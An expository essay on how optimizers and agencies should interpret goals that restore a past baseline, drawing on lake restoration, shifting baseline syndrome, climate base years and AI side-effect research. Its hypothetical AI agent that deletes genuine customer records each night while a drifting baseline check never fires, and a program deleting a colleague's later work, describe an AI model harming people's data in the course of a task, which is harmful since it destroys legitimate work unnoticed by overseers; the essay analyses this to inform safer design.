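# Goals That Restore a Past State: How an Optimizer Should Read a Historical Baseline

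## What a goal tied to a past date asks for

A restoration goal is an objective, pursued by a human or machine agent, to return something to a past condition. The reference date is the moment or period of that condition. Governments set such goals for polluted lakes and old buildings, judges take one on when they ask what a clause meant to the people who adopted it, and programmers give one to software whenever they ask it to undo something. A restoration goal can usually be stated in one sentence, but carrying it out requires several decisions that the sentence does not settle.

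An environmental agency has orders to return a lake to its 1950 condition. A court must apply a 1791 ban on "unreasonable searches" to a mobile phone. If its judges follow originalism, they ask how readers in 1791 understood the words. Originalism is the family of views that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted and that this meaning constrains judges. A programmer tells a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands, to put a folder back the way it was on Tuesday.

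In all three examples, people have legitimately made, changed or come to rely on things since the reference date. Families have built houses by the lake, lawyers have come to rely on two centuries of rulings, and a colleague saved a report into the folder on Wednesday. We call such things "later work", and they cause much of the trouble with restoration goals.

### The goal as a formula

An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that score best on a stated objective, and the objective is the rule that gives the score. An AI agent can be an optimizer, and a public agency with a target and a budget behaves a little like one. To hand an optimizer a restoration goal, someone has to turn "bring it back" into something with a score. The skeleton looks like this: choose the actions that minimise

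d(f(s), f(b))

where

- s is the present state of the thing, which the actions change;
- b is the baseline, the state against which the optimizer compares the present, whether an actual past state or a hypothetical one;
- f selects the features, a feature being one describable property of a state, such as a phosphorus level, a species or a file's contents;
- d is the distance measure, the rule that turns differences in features into one number to reduce.

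Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, is a simple real example with one feature, clarity, measured as the greatest depth at which a 10-inch white disk remains visible from the surface. The two states and more than 80 organisations are trying to restore clarity to 97.4 feet, the average for 1967 to 1971. UC Davis gives the 2025 average as 69.2 feet in *2025 Lake Tahoe Clarity Report Released*. Here f(b) is 97.4 and f(s) is 69.2, so d is found by subtraction and equals 28.2 feet. If the goal included a second feature, such as the number of native fish species, someone would have to decide how many feet of clarity one species is worth.

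The formula has a close relative in reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, review methods that subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it moves the world away from a baseline. In simplified notation:

R = R_spec − λ · d(s, b)

R_spec is the reward for the designer's specified task, and λ is the weight on the penalty relative to that reward. The formula uses distance to restrain an agent that is doing something else, such as running a factory, whereas in a restoration goal, reducing the distance is the task. Lindner and colleagues treat the baseline, the distance measure and the weight as separate design decisions, each with its own ways of going wrong, and this also applies to restoration goals. For example, a perfect record of 1950 does not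 help an agency that compares the wrong features.

They also connect the problem to an old one in AI, the frame problem, in which a designer has to specify what should stay the same as well as what should change. The skeleton above handles this badly because it pulls every feature inside f back towards the baseline and puts no limit on what happens to features outside f.

The formula fits the legal case only loosely because a court has no number to reduce. But the judges still need a date, a record, and a view about which parts of the old meaning apply to phones.

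### What the sentence leaves open

A goal that names 1950 doesn't fully settle the date, because a lake in March differs from the same lake in August. The Tahoe programme uses a five-year average, which smooths out the seasons. The target probably also includes some damage, because UC Davis researchers documented a loss of clarity in the 1950s and 1960s, before or during the reference years. For historic buildings, the US National Park Service, in *The Secretary of the Interior's Standards for the Treatment of Historic Properties*, asks the people in charge to select a "restoration period" and justify it before work begins. They should choose the building's most significant period, which is a judgement about value as much as about history.

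An optimizer can't observe b directly, only the measurements, photographs, backups or documents that survive, and somebody has to choose which of them to trust. The same standards allow a missing feature to be replaced only on documentary and physical evidence, and they rule out conjecture and designs that nobody ever built. That rule is sensible for a porch, but a lake agency that followed it strictly could restore only what somebody happened to measure in 1950.

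The goal also has to cover more features than it first appears. Shiga Prefecture, which surrounds Japan's Lake Biwa, tells its residents that clear water alone does not give a lake a good environment. Getting each feature right separately is not enough either. The National Park Service forbids combining features that never existed together, and an optimizer could easily do this by taking the lake's fish from a survey in one year and its water level from another. Every number would match the record, even though the lake was never in that combined state.

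The words of the goal also need interpreting, especially "restore" and "condition". The National Park Service distinguishes four treatments for historic properties that people conflate in everyday speech: preservation maintains what exists, rehabilitation adapts it to a new use, restoration re-establishes its form at a past period, and reconstruction makes a new copy. The European Union's 2024 Nature Restoration Regulation defines the aim of restoration as "good condition", meaning that a habitat's structure, functions and typical species show the integrity and resilience they need to last. This definition contains no past date. Two agencies, one following the European rule and the other the American one, could both report that they had restored a marsh, even if the two marshes had little in common.

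The agency also has to choose whether b is the lake as it was in 1950 or the lake as it would be today if nobody had polluted it. These differ because the climate has changed since 1950 and the lake would have changed with it. Some restoration thinkers lean towards the second. *Past Imperfect* (Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma 2012), a history of baselines in North American conservation, describes Andrew Light and Eric Higgs's view that restorers should let ecological change continue along a similar path rather than try to copy a past moment perfectly.

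Finally, someone has to decide when to stop. Tahoe's average clarity rose from 62.3 feet in 2024 to 69.2 feet in 2025, but UC Davis found no statistically significant difference between 2025 and other recent years. If the goal has no tolerance, an optimizer would respond to changes of several feet that may be noise. The decision also depends on cost, since the last foot of clarity may well cost more to restore than the first ten.

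Work done after the baseline date does not appear in the formula. If f leaves it out, the optimizer may destroy it while pursuing something else. If f includes it, it counts as a difference from the baseline to be removed. Such removal can be deliberate. The National Park Service's *Guidelines for Restoring Cultural Landscapes* list parking lots among the later features that a restoration may take out, and give the example of the courtyard at Eugene O'Neill's Tao House in California, where the plan removed walks from after the chosen period. The guidelines call for documenting historic features before removing them. But Alagona and colleagues report strong local opposition to mine restorations that would erase every sign of a community's working history.

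### Why people set goals this way

One reason to tie a goal to a past date is that the past state is known to be possible. Researchers lowered a disk into Lake Tahoe and could see it down to 97 feet, so nobody has to prove that the lake can be that clear. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lake was that clear in the climate of the time and with fewer people around it, but it is still more evidence than there is for a target with no historical basis.

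A past state is also concrete, because a date lets people look up what conditions were like. Alagona and colleagues point out that we can't begin to answer many practical questions in conservation without history, such as how many wolves an area once held or how often fire has to pass through a jack pine forest for the trees to regenerate.

The third reason is that a date limits discretion. The goal "Make the lake healthy" lets an agency define health as whatever it has already achieved, whereas a figure from 1970 is hard to reinterpret. Some judges favor historical meaning for the same reason. It is less clear how much discretion a date removes, because whoever picks the date, the record and the features still has plenty. Alagona and colleagues call all baseline targets arbitrary for ecosystems that never stop changing. They still want restorers to consider the past, because they argue that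 without it local communities lose the one reference point from which they can take part in the decisions, and restoration is left to engineers.

### Why a strong optimizer exposes the gaps

People often give each other incomplete instructions, and it usually works. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid only to carry boxes would walk around the vase, because her contract also has implied terms, which come from law, custom and the prospect of embarrassment. She applies them without noticing.

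An intern who has to restore a folder to how it was on Tuesday does the same. She sees Wednesday's report, guesses that nobody wants to lose it, and moves it somewhere safe or asks about it. A program that only minimises the difference from Tuesday's backup deletes the report, because the backup doesn't contain it. Coding agents built on language models have absorbed much of this background from human text, but how reliably they act on it has to be measured. A fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would not replace this background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase may be right.

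Gaps in an objective matter more when the optimizer is more capable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world, where limited resources force trade-offs between them and the objective mentions only some. They prove that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower an unmentioned attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and score higher.

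In the paper's example, a content recommender has four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, an optimizer that counts only two of them raises those to about 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

The theorem covers objectives where more is always better. A restoration goal instead minimizes the distance from a baseline, and because that distance cannot fall below zero, an optimizer that reaches the baseline gains nothing from further effort. This is a reason to prefer "97.4 feet" to "as clear as possible" as a target. However, this protection applies only once the target is reached. Tahoe has been far short of its target for decades, and as long as a gap remains, an optimizer can sacrifice any unlisted feature to narrow it.

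This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. Options with very high scores tend to have large discrepancies, so picking the top scorers partly means picking options the measure overrates. If extreme discrepancies are rare enough, pushing the measure further merely stops helping, but if they are common, it can do harm. As a rough guide for the harmful case, the paper suggests that even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top half of the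 options may be counterproductive.

For a lake, an extreme discrepancy might be an algicide that clears the water within weeks and poisons the fish. A lake manager would dismiss the idea or never consider it, but an optimizer that searches widely and scores options only on water clarity would rank it near the top.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can know in advance how far it is safe to optimize. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization to avoid losing control of such systems. That conclusion rests on further premises about powerful agents. The case of the lake needs only the narrower point that the agency cannot tell from its clarity readings when further gains have started to harm the lake in other ways.

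### A lake to return to 1950

In 1950, a hypothetical lake had 8 micrograms of phosphorus per litre of water, several species of native whitefish, and a shore of reeds and pasture. Phosphorus is a nutrient that washes in from farms and sewage and feeds algae. Today the lake has 40 micrograms per litre, the native whitefish are gone, and 300 houses stand on the shore. The agency's instruction is to return the lake to its 1950 condition.

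Phosphorus in Upper Lake Constance, on the northern edge of the Alps, rose from about 7 micrograms per litre in the 1950s to more than 80 in the early 1980s, according to *Reversed evolution of grazer resistance to cyanobacteria*. Before the pollution, the lake had four whitefish species. *Phenotypic and genetic divergence within a single whitefish form* distinguishes them partly by where they spawned, one more than 70 metres down and another in the shallows by the shore. *A taxonomic revision of ten whitefish species* records that nutrient pollution in Swiss lakes coincided with the collapse and extinction of native whitefish. People also stocked many of these lakes with whitefish from elsewhere, which interbred with the local ones. The whitefish that anglers catch in Lake Sempach today are probably not the original population.

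Lake Biwa is a similar case to the houses. The Lake Biwa Comprehensive Preservation Liaison Coordination Council's *Lake Biwa Comprehensive Preservation Initiatives* shows a 1955 photograph of someone washing rice at the water's edge, next to a 1997 photograph of the same spot, which had become a road. The council's first-stage goal, for 1999 to 2010, was to cut the pollution flowing into the lake to its level in the late 1960s. The council estimated that this pollution fell to roughly its level of forty years earlier, but algal blooms continued, waterweed spread, and the council still listed falling catches of native fish among its problems.

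In the hypothetical lake, if f contains only phosphorus, the distance is 32 micrograms, and the agency can bring it to zero even if the lake has no native fish. If f also contains the fish, someone has to decide which fish would count, because the original ones are gone. If f contains the shore as well, the 300 houses add to the distance, and demolishing one improves the score just as removing phosphorus does. Demolishing the sewage works also improves the score, because it wasn't there in 1950 either, even though it keeps the phosphorus from rising further.

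## Choosing the date and keeping it from drifting

The instruction to the lake agency named 1950, but it could as easily have named 1920 or 1975. People often pick a date because monitoring began then, or because someone at the agency remembers the lake from that time. Dates chosen in these ways tend to fall after much of the damage, and they can move later each time somebody renews the goal. Ecologists call this drift a shifting baseline, because each generation takes the condition it first knew as normal.

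### Pauly's argument

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the problem in a one-page essay in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it first encounters, both their size and their mix of species, as normal. It then measures changes and sets recovery targets against that baseline. Fishing meanwhile reduces the stocks, so the next generation starts from a lower baseline and sets lower targets. Over several generations most of the fish can vanish without anyone recording a large loss, because nobody compares the present with stocks from before their own career.

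Pauly wanted fisheries science to make more use of old anecdotes. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets. Tuna later became so rare there that a scientist who started work in the 1980s would have had little reason to include them in a restoration target.

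Shifting baseline syndrome was observed before it was named. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) point to a 1903 report by H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries superintendent. Dannevig had answers from fishers on whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. The answers changed steadily with the fishers' age, and Dannevig concluded that the supply was gradually changing.

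Researchers distinguish two ways people lose knowledge of past conditions. In generational amnesia, younger people never saw the earlier condition and nobody told them about it. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change forget it and believe things were always like this. An agency can counter generational amnesia by asking its oldest staff, but to counter personal amnesia it needs a record made at the time.

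People may adjust their sense of normal quickly. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019) draws on 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016. People posted about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but less so if similar weather had occurred in recent years. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* reports that people seem to compare the weather with a period of about two to eight years. People's other posts stayed more negative during the extremes, so they had stopped remarking on the conditions without becoming comfortable in them. Their silence about the weather also doesn't prove that they had forgotten what it used to be like.

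### Losses older than the records

The ecological half of Pauly's argument, that much of the loss came before anyone was counting, has good support. In the Florida Keys, conventional data on reef fish go back only to 1979. For earlier years, McClenachan's *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* uses photographs of fish caught by passengers on Key West charter boats. After each trip, the largest fish were hung on a display board. The boards had stayed the same size since the 1950s, so McClenachan could measure each fish against the board and estimate its weight. The sample contained 1,275 fish, 865 from 1956 to 1985 and 410 from 2007. The average weight fell from 19.9 kilograms in the late 1950s to 2.3 kilograms in 2007.

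Most of this fall came from a change in species. Large groupers made up 66 per cent of the displayed weight in the late 1950s, whereas small snappers dominated in 2007. McClenachan found no significant decline in length within most groups. Sharks were the clear exception, with their average length falling from 195 centimetres to 91. Bans on catching two large groupers explain part of the change, but the overall decline remained significant when McClenachan left out protected species. The photographs show only what anglers brought back, which is an indirect guide to what lived on the reef.

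The price of a trip stayed at about 40 to 48 dollars in 2007 money. Perhaps customers' expectations had fallen along with the catch, or they were mostly paying for a day at sea. An agency that took the oldest photograph, from 1956, as its baseline would still be aiming at a depleted reef. Practical Fishkeeping's *Old photographs show decline in predatory fish stocks* notes that reef sharks had been declining since the 1930s and 1940s, and that commercial boats had fished for large groupers since the 1880s.

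Gaget, Brommer and Galewski (2025), in *Shifting the baseline for waterbird and seabird conservation in Europe*, looked for the same problem across Europe. Most bird monitoring there began after the 1970s, so a species that collapsed in 1930 and then held steady looks healthy in the data. They combined old literature with monitoring reports to reconstruct trends from 1900 to 2018 for 170 breeding species, and found enough evidence to assess 88. The risk of a shifted baseline was high for 28 of these and probably high for 7, about 40 per cent in total. It was low or probably low for the other 53. The 88 species with usable histories may not be typical of the other 82, so the 40 per cent may not hold for all 170.

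*Bird conservation threatened by shifting baseline syndrome* (2025), from the research institute Tour du Valat, gives some examples. The black tern and the corncrake have declined for more than a century, so a target based on their 1970s numbers would leave most of the loss unrestored. The greater flamingo had almost disappeared from western Europe in the 1960s and has since recolonised the Mediterranean. A 1960s baseline would have made almost any later number look like a success.

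A late baseline also makes the rate of loss look lower. *How should we bend the curve of biodiversity loss* compares a depleted ecosystem to a house that loses less with each burglary. The most vulnerable species went first, so the survivors look robust. Something similar happens when ecologists use a nearby forest to estimate what farmland was like before it was cleared. In *Shifting baselines increase the risk of misinterpreting biodiversity trends*, Dellavalle, Devenish and colleagues (2026) surveyed birds across five West African landscapes. Small forests had already lost many of their large and specialised birds, so clearing them appeared to do less harm.

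### Whether people's standards drift

The psychological half of the argument is harder to test, because a researcher has to know what was there before deciding that people have forgotten it. In 2009, Papworth and colleagues set two conditions that later researchers have adopted: the environment must have changed, and people's perceptions must have changed with it in a way that varies by age or experience. They applied these tests to hunters in Gabon and to Yorkshire villagers asked about local birds, and found signs of both generational and personal amnesia among the villagers.

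Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*. They asked 330 people about long-term changes in ten British bird species and compared the answers with monitoring data. Older people's answers matched the data better than younger people's, and older people were also more likely to see a need for action on three declining species.

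*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the widest survey of the evidence. It covers 73 studies with 77 measures of how people of different ages saw environmental change. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people held the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or perceived more change. The share was 22 of 23 for fisheries and other depleted resources, and 24 of 31 for climate.

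That count is lopsided, but Soga and Gaston recorded only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. The studies averaged 2 out of 5 for quality, and about four-fifths of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers. All the studies questioned different age groups at a single point instead of following the same people over time. Older people may also exaggerate the past. Soga and Gaston think this is unlikely to matter much, since almost all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse, but most of the studies lacked the historical data to check.

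In *Shifting Gears for the Use of the Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, Guerrero-Gatica, Aliste and Simonetti (2019) found that only 8 of 152 publications on the syndrome had data on both measured and perceived abundance. When they pooled these 8, they found a significant decline in perceived abundance but not in measured abundance. They suspect that the studies often asked people about one set of species and measured another. With so few studies, I hesitate to read much into the pooled result in either direction. Research on climate perceptions has a related problem. Rusere, Stanley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 204 articles and found that inconsistent methods obscure how well perceptions match weather records.

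Some studies that compare perceptions with measurements find little drift. Zelli, Legatelois and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting baseline syndrome in the fishing community of Barcelona*, found no significant discrepancy between fishers' accounts of six species and scientific stock assessments. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, surveyed 1,018 people about a new district of Harbin, in China, where nature had declined and then partly recovered. The river had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. Most respondents judged the changes correctly. How long they had known the place predicted their knowledge, but their age did not. This suggests that age is a poor stand-in for experience in a district where many people arrived recently.

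Drift matters most for a restoration goal when it affects the people who set targets. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor birds or set targets for them in England. Experience had no significant effect on their views of current, maximum or target numbers for six species. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice.

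According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, the UK's conservation advisers wrote restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, in 2012 from the previous ten years' data. In those objectives, they ignored two centuries of loss and did not consider restoring the fish communities. A planner who uses only recent data will set a low target like this one regardless of what anyone remembers. I think there is better evidence that low targets result from records that start late than from failing memories.

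Late-starting records are also easier to fix. Alleway and colleagues describe how researchers in eastern Australia reconstructed snapper catches for up to 60 years before the existing baseline, and how the official assessment model was then changed to start earlier. How much to trust such old sources is a separate problem.

### How far the date moves the target

Even a planner with perfect records has to choose which date to restore. Island Press, an environmental publisher, describes 1492 as the usual benchmark for restoration in North America. To meet it, restorers remove exotic species, reintroduce native ones and repair habitat. *Re-wilding North America* (Donlan, Greene and colleagues, 2005) proposed going back 13,000 years instead, to before the continent lost most of its large animals. Mammoths are extinct, so the plan relied on living relatives and substitutes. *Pleistocene Park*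 (Rubenstein and colleagues) lists African and Asian elephants, lions, cheetahs and Bactrian camels among the candidates.

The wild horse shows what the choice does to an optimizer. Horses evolved in North America, died out there around the end of the last ice age, and returned with the Spanish after 1492. With a 1492 baseline, every mustang adds to the distance and the optimizer should remove it. With the older baseline, the same mustang counts as progress. (American lawyers have a similar dispute about whether 1791 or 1868 should fix the meaning of some constitutional rights.)

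Choosing a date also implies a view of who did the damage. The 13,000-year date fits the view that the first human arrivals hunted the large animals to extinction. Scientific American traces this idea to Paul Martin of the University of Arizona and describes it as highly controversial when he proposed it. The 1492 date fits the view that Europeans did the damage, but it encourages people to imagine that the continent was untouched before then. Alleway and colleagues object that this picture erases the Indigenous people who had looked after the land for thousands of years, and that colonisers used such pictures to justify taking it. They also warn against nostalgia, because people who expect nature only to decline can mistake a recovering species for an invasive one.

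Turner (2025), in *The "Shifting Baseline Syndrome" Concept Can Apply to Ecosystem Process Rates*, asks whether "baseline" still means anything when people have altered nearly every natural process. I think it does, as long as whoever sets the goal treats the date as a choice and tests it. The agency can run its formula with 1920, 1950 and 1975 and see which decisions change. If it would need to reduce phosphorus under all three dates, it can start doing so while people still disagree about the date.

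A small shift in the date can matter a lot when the target is tight. The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming to 1.5°C above "pre-industrial levels" but gives no date. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, uses the average temperature for 1850–1900, the earliest period with thermometer readings from enough of the globe to estimate it. By then factories had been burning coal for a century. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimates that the world warmed by about 0.1°C between around 1750 and 1850–1900, with a likely range from 0.1°C of cooling to 0.3°C of warming.

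The same assessment's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. So 0.1°C corresponds to roughly 220 billion tonnes (0.1 / 0.45 × 1,000), or about five years of emissions at the current rate. Moving the baseline back to 1750 while keeping the 1.5°C limit would remove that much from the remaining budget, but it wouldn't make the climate more dangerous at a given temperature. Scientists have mostly estimated the harms of 1.5°C of warming relative to 1850–1900, so anyone who moves the date should reconsider the limit as well.

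### Who gains from the date

Changing the baseline date changes the target, and therefore how much each party has to do to meet it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set most rich countries' emission limits for 2008–2012 as percentages of their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine had to stay at or below their 1990 levels. But after the Soviet economy collapsed, Russian emissions had fallen by about a third and Ukrainian emissions by about half by 1997. Both countries therefore received far more allowances than they needed and could sell the surplus to countries that were over their limits. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because a buyer could meet its target without anyone cutting emissions. The total surplus across all countries at the end of the period was estimated at about 13 billion tonnes, nearly half of it Russian and about a fifth Ukrainian.

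The choice of base year also helped other governments. Australia won a clause that let it count emissions from land clearing in its 1990 baseline. Clearing had been high that year and had since fallen, which made the target easier to meet. In 2009 the United States offered to cut emissions by 17 per cent from their 2005 level by 2020. Its emissions were near their peak in 2005, and the same offer was a cut of about 4 per cent from the 1990 level. But France had built most of its nuclear plants before 1990 and got no credit for the coal it had already stopped burning.

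Kyoto's negotiators picked a year that had already passed, so countries could argue about how to count their 1990 emissions but could not change them. If people know a baseline date in advance, they can change the state itself before then. If the lake agency announces that it will protect all reeds still standing next January, a landowner who wants to build has a reason to cut them in December. Lueck and Michael documented this kind of behaviour in 2003. They found that landowners in North Carolina cut their pines earlier when endangered red-cockaded woodpeckers lived nearby, apparently to keep the birds from moving in and bringing legal restrictions with them.

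The usual defence is to backdate the baseline. The EU adopted its deforestation law in 2023 with a cut-off of 31 December 2020, so landowners gained nothing by clearing forest while legislators debated the law. England requires most developers to leave nature 10 per cent better off than before they built, which would reward anyone who bulldozed the site before the survey. To prevent this, the law uses the earlier, higher value if someone has degraded the site since 30 January 2020 without planning permission. Backdating only works if a record from the earlier date exists and governments don't change the date later. Brazil's 2012 Forest Code excused many landowners from fully restoring land they had illegally cleared before July 2008, so landowners may well expect another amnesty.

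The EU's Nature Restoration Regulation mostly avoids the problem by tying its targets to what habitats need rather than to a date. For each habitat type, governments must work out a "favourable reference area", roughly the smallest area that the habitat and its typical species need to survive in the long term. Draining a marsh today doesn't reduce the area that marsh species need. Governments still use history as evidence. The European Commission proposed in 2022 that they consider documented losses over at least the last 70 years. The adopted text instead lists records of historical distribution and projected climate change as factors to consider, and leaves governments more room to decide how far back to look.

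For farmland birds, however, the regulation does use a recent date, setting each country's index at 100 on 1 September 2025. Countries with historically more depleted populations must reach 130 by 2050 and the others 115. The higher target only partly makes up for the low start. If a country's farmland birds had fallen by 40 per cent since 1990, reaching 130 would bring them back to 78 per cent of their 1990 level. Governments had until 1 September 2026 to submit draft restoration plans. The Commission then has six months to comment and governments another six to finish, so on that timetable the reference areas are still provisional in late 2026.

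### When an agent re-reads its baseline

Software can reproduce Pauly's problem even when nobody forgets or lobbies. Suppose a company has an AI agent tidy a database of 10,000 customer records every night. As a safeguard, the agent saves a copy of the database at the start of each run as its baseline, and it stops and calls for help if the result differs from that copy by more than 8 per cent. But the agent mistakes some genuine customers for duplicates, and each run deletes 5 per cent of the records.

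After n runs, 10,000 × 0.95ⁿ records remain:

| Runs | Records left | Loss against the re-read baseline | Loss against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9,025 | 5% | 9.75% |
| 10 | 5,987 | 5% | 40% |
| 20 | 3,585 | 5% | 64% |

The check never fails, because each run uses the previous night's damaged records as its baseline. If the baseline had been the original copy, the same check would have stopped the agent on the second night. Restoring the baseline after run 20 wouldn't help much, because it would bring back only the records that existed when run 20 began.

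A baseline can drift by accident. Research on side effects often uses a starting-state baseline, the state of the environment when the agent was switched on. If a scheduler restarts the agent every night, the baseline moves each time.

Averaging over recent runs doesn't solve the problem, because a moving average can show that something is declining but not how long the decline has lasted. If the agent compares the database with the average of its last five baselines, excluding the current result, the measured loss settles at about 14.5 per cent and stays there while the fault continues. That would trigger the alarm if the tolerance were 8 per cent, but not if it were 15 per cent, even with nearly all the records gone.

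The original copy should be kept somewhere the agent can't overwrite, and the safer way to update it is to add only the changes that a person or a trusted process has approved, such as a new account or a customer's request to close one. A deletion that nobody approved then still shows up as a difference, even if it happened months ago. If the copy is never updated, legitimate changes also count as differences, and as customers join and leave, these alone will exceed 8 per cent after a few months. Staff who are tired of false alarms will then either raise the tolerance or replace the old copy with a fresh one, which includes whatever damage the agent has done so far.

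## Reconstructing the past state from incomplete records

A company can keep a copy of its database, but the agency has no such copy of the lake in 1950 and has to infer the baseline from whatever records survive. The people who made those records rarely had restoration in mind.

### What the records miss

In the 1920s the naturalist Ernest Thompson Seton calculated that 65 million bison lived in North America before Europeans arrived, and called this a "safe estimate". According to Alagona and colleagues, naturalists started from explorers' reports, used the density of the livestock that had replaced the bison to guess how many animals the land could support, and multiplied by the bison's presumed range. Each step is unreliable, because explorers often wrote to serve political or institutional aims, cattle may reveal little about bison, and density varies across a range. Seton also ignored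 Indigenous hunting, which changed when hunters acquired guns and horses. Even an accurate explorer could have misled him, because Indigenous hunting had declined in some places in the decades before the explorer arrived, and wildlife there may have been unusually abundant. Alagona and colleagues complain that conservationists too often adopt such figures without examining the methods behind them.

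Catch records give numbers, but only for what fishers landed. A falling catch can mean fewer fish, fewer boats or a lower price, and a species that nobody could sell may not appear at all. For earlier periods, researchers mostly have written descriptions. Fortibuoni, Libralato and colleagues (2010), in *Coding Early Naturalists' Accounts into Long-Term Fish Community Changes*, turned naturalists' descriptions of the northern Adriatic into rough scores and calibrated them against the make-up of fishery landings to produce a 200-year series. This works only if naturalists in 1800 and 1900 meant roughly the same thing when they called a fish common. That is doubtful if each generation judges abundance by what it grew up with.

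Photographs have a similar weakness, since people photograph what they find remarkable. The trophy fish of Key West are an example.

Sediment cores preserve evidence regardless of what people at the time chose to record. Alagona and colleagues mention a roadless jungle in Panama that people believed was untouched until cores revealed ash and maize pollen from 4,000 years ago. Cores can also hold traces of animals. Kuwae, Tamai and colleagues (2020), in *Sedimentary DNA tracks decadal-centennial changes in fish abundance*, measured the DNA of three common fish species in cores from the oxygen-free floor of Beppu Bay in Japan. But a core usually blurs several years together, wind can carry pollen in from elsewhere, and many species leave no trace that anyone knows how to interpret.

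People may remember how common a species was even if no official counted it. The biologist Kristin Berry relied heavily on interviews to document the decline of the desert tortoise in the American Southwest. Some colleagues doubted the interviews, but biologists came to agree that densities had fallen by up to 90 per cent in some areas. The government designated 6.4 million acres of the Mojave Desert as critical habitat, based partly on these recollections.

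Indigenous knowledge can reach further back than one lifetime, and it often includes how people used a place as well as what lived there. Researchers have used Inuit accounts to trace long-term changes in a caribou population. *Shifting seas*, an overview of research on past human impacts on the ocean, describes a study of how colonisation affected the Tsleil-Waututh Nation in British Columbia. The Nation asked for the study, and its members took part. Indigenous knowledge may not take the form of the counts an optimizer needs, and where colonisers removed people from a place, those people could no longer observe it.

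### The seas off Wales

Systematic fish surveys in the north-east Atlantic began only around the 1980s. *Century-scale loss and change in the fishes and fisheries* (2024), by the marine scientist Alec Moore and colleagues, reconstructs the fish and fisheries of Wales's Irish Sea coast from the 13th to the 20th century, using fisheries reports, naturalists' accounts, newspapers, nautical charts and recipes. They found strong evidence that Wales had lost a herring fishery that had been important since at least the 13th century, along with fisheries for many species that live near the seabed or the shore.

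Moore (2024), in *We gathered centuries-old written records*, describes a source found by accident, a digitised copy of a 1686 book on fish in which an 18th-century Welsh owner had scribbled local observations in the margins. The notes mention more than a million herring caught in one night near Aberystwyth, and angelsharks "in plenty" in Cardigan Bay. People write down a catch of a million herring because it is exceptional, so it would be a bad estimate of a normal night's catch. The broader finding is more secure, because tax collectors, cooks and newspaper reporters had different reasons for mentioning fish and are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But these sources mostly show that a species was present and that people caught a lot of it, and they don't give the agency a number to put in its formula.

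In *Near disappearance of the Angelshark Squatina squatina over half a century*, Hiddink, Shepperson and colleagues (2019) tried to quantify the decline of one species. Scientific trawls in north-west Europe had caught only two angelsharks in over 40 years and more than 25,000 hauls, so the researchers gathered 1,860 records from other sources. Over half came from interviews with 172 people, and most of the rest came from charter skippers' logbooks. The researchers also had to check photographs in an angling magazine to confirm the species, because anglers called the angelshark "monkfish", a name also used for an unrelated fish.

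The raw reports rose after the 1970s before falling, but many of the interviewees were too young to be at sea in 1970, and people forget. The researchers assumed that everyone started watching at 19 and forgot 1 per cent of their sightings each year, so that they would recall about 62 per cent of the sharks they saw in 1970. With these corrections, estimated abundance fell by 70 per cent between 1970 and 2016.

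A second method gave a decline of 61 to 76 per cent if observation effort had stayed constant. If effort had grown about tenfold, as the interviewees' ages suggested, the decline was as large as 97 per cent, measured from 1989. For every 100 sharks left today, there would have been about 330 before a 70 per cent decline, or more than 3,000 before a 97 per cent decline. An agency choosing a single baseline could cite the same interviews for either figure.

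### A blank is not a zero

An optimizer can restore only what its baseline contains. Oyster reefs had all but vanished from southern Australia, and Alleway and colleagues describe how people were unaware of the loss until researchers documented it from historical evidence. Governments and private funders then began to pay for restoration, and by 2023 more than 40 shellfish reef projects were planned or under way across five states. A restoration goal written before that research could have left the reefs out of its baseline, and an optimizer could then have met the goal without restoring any oysters.

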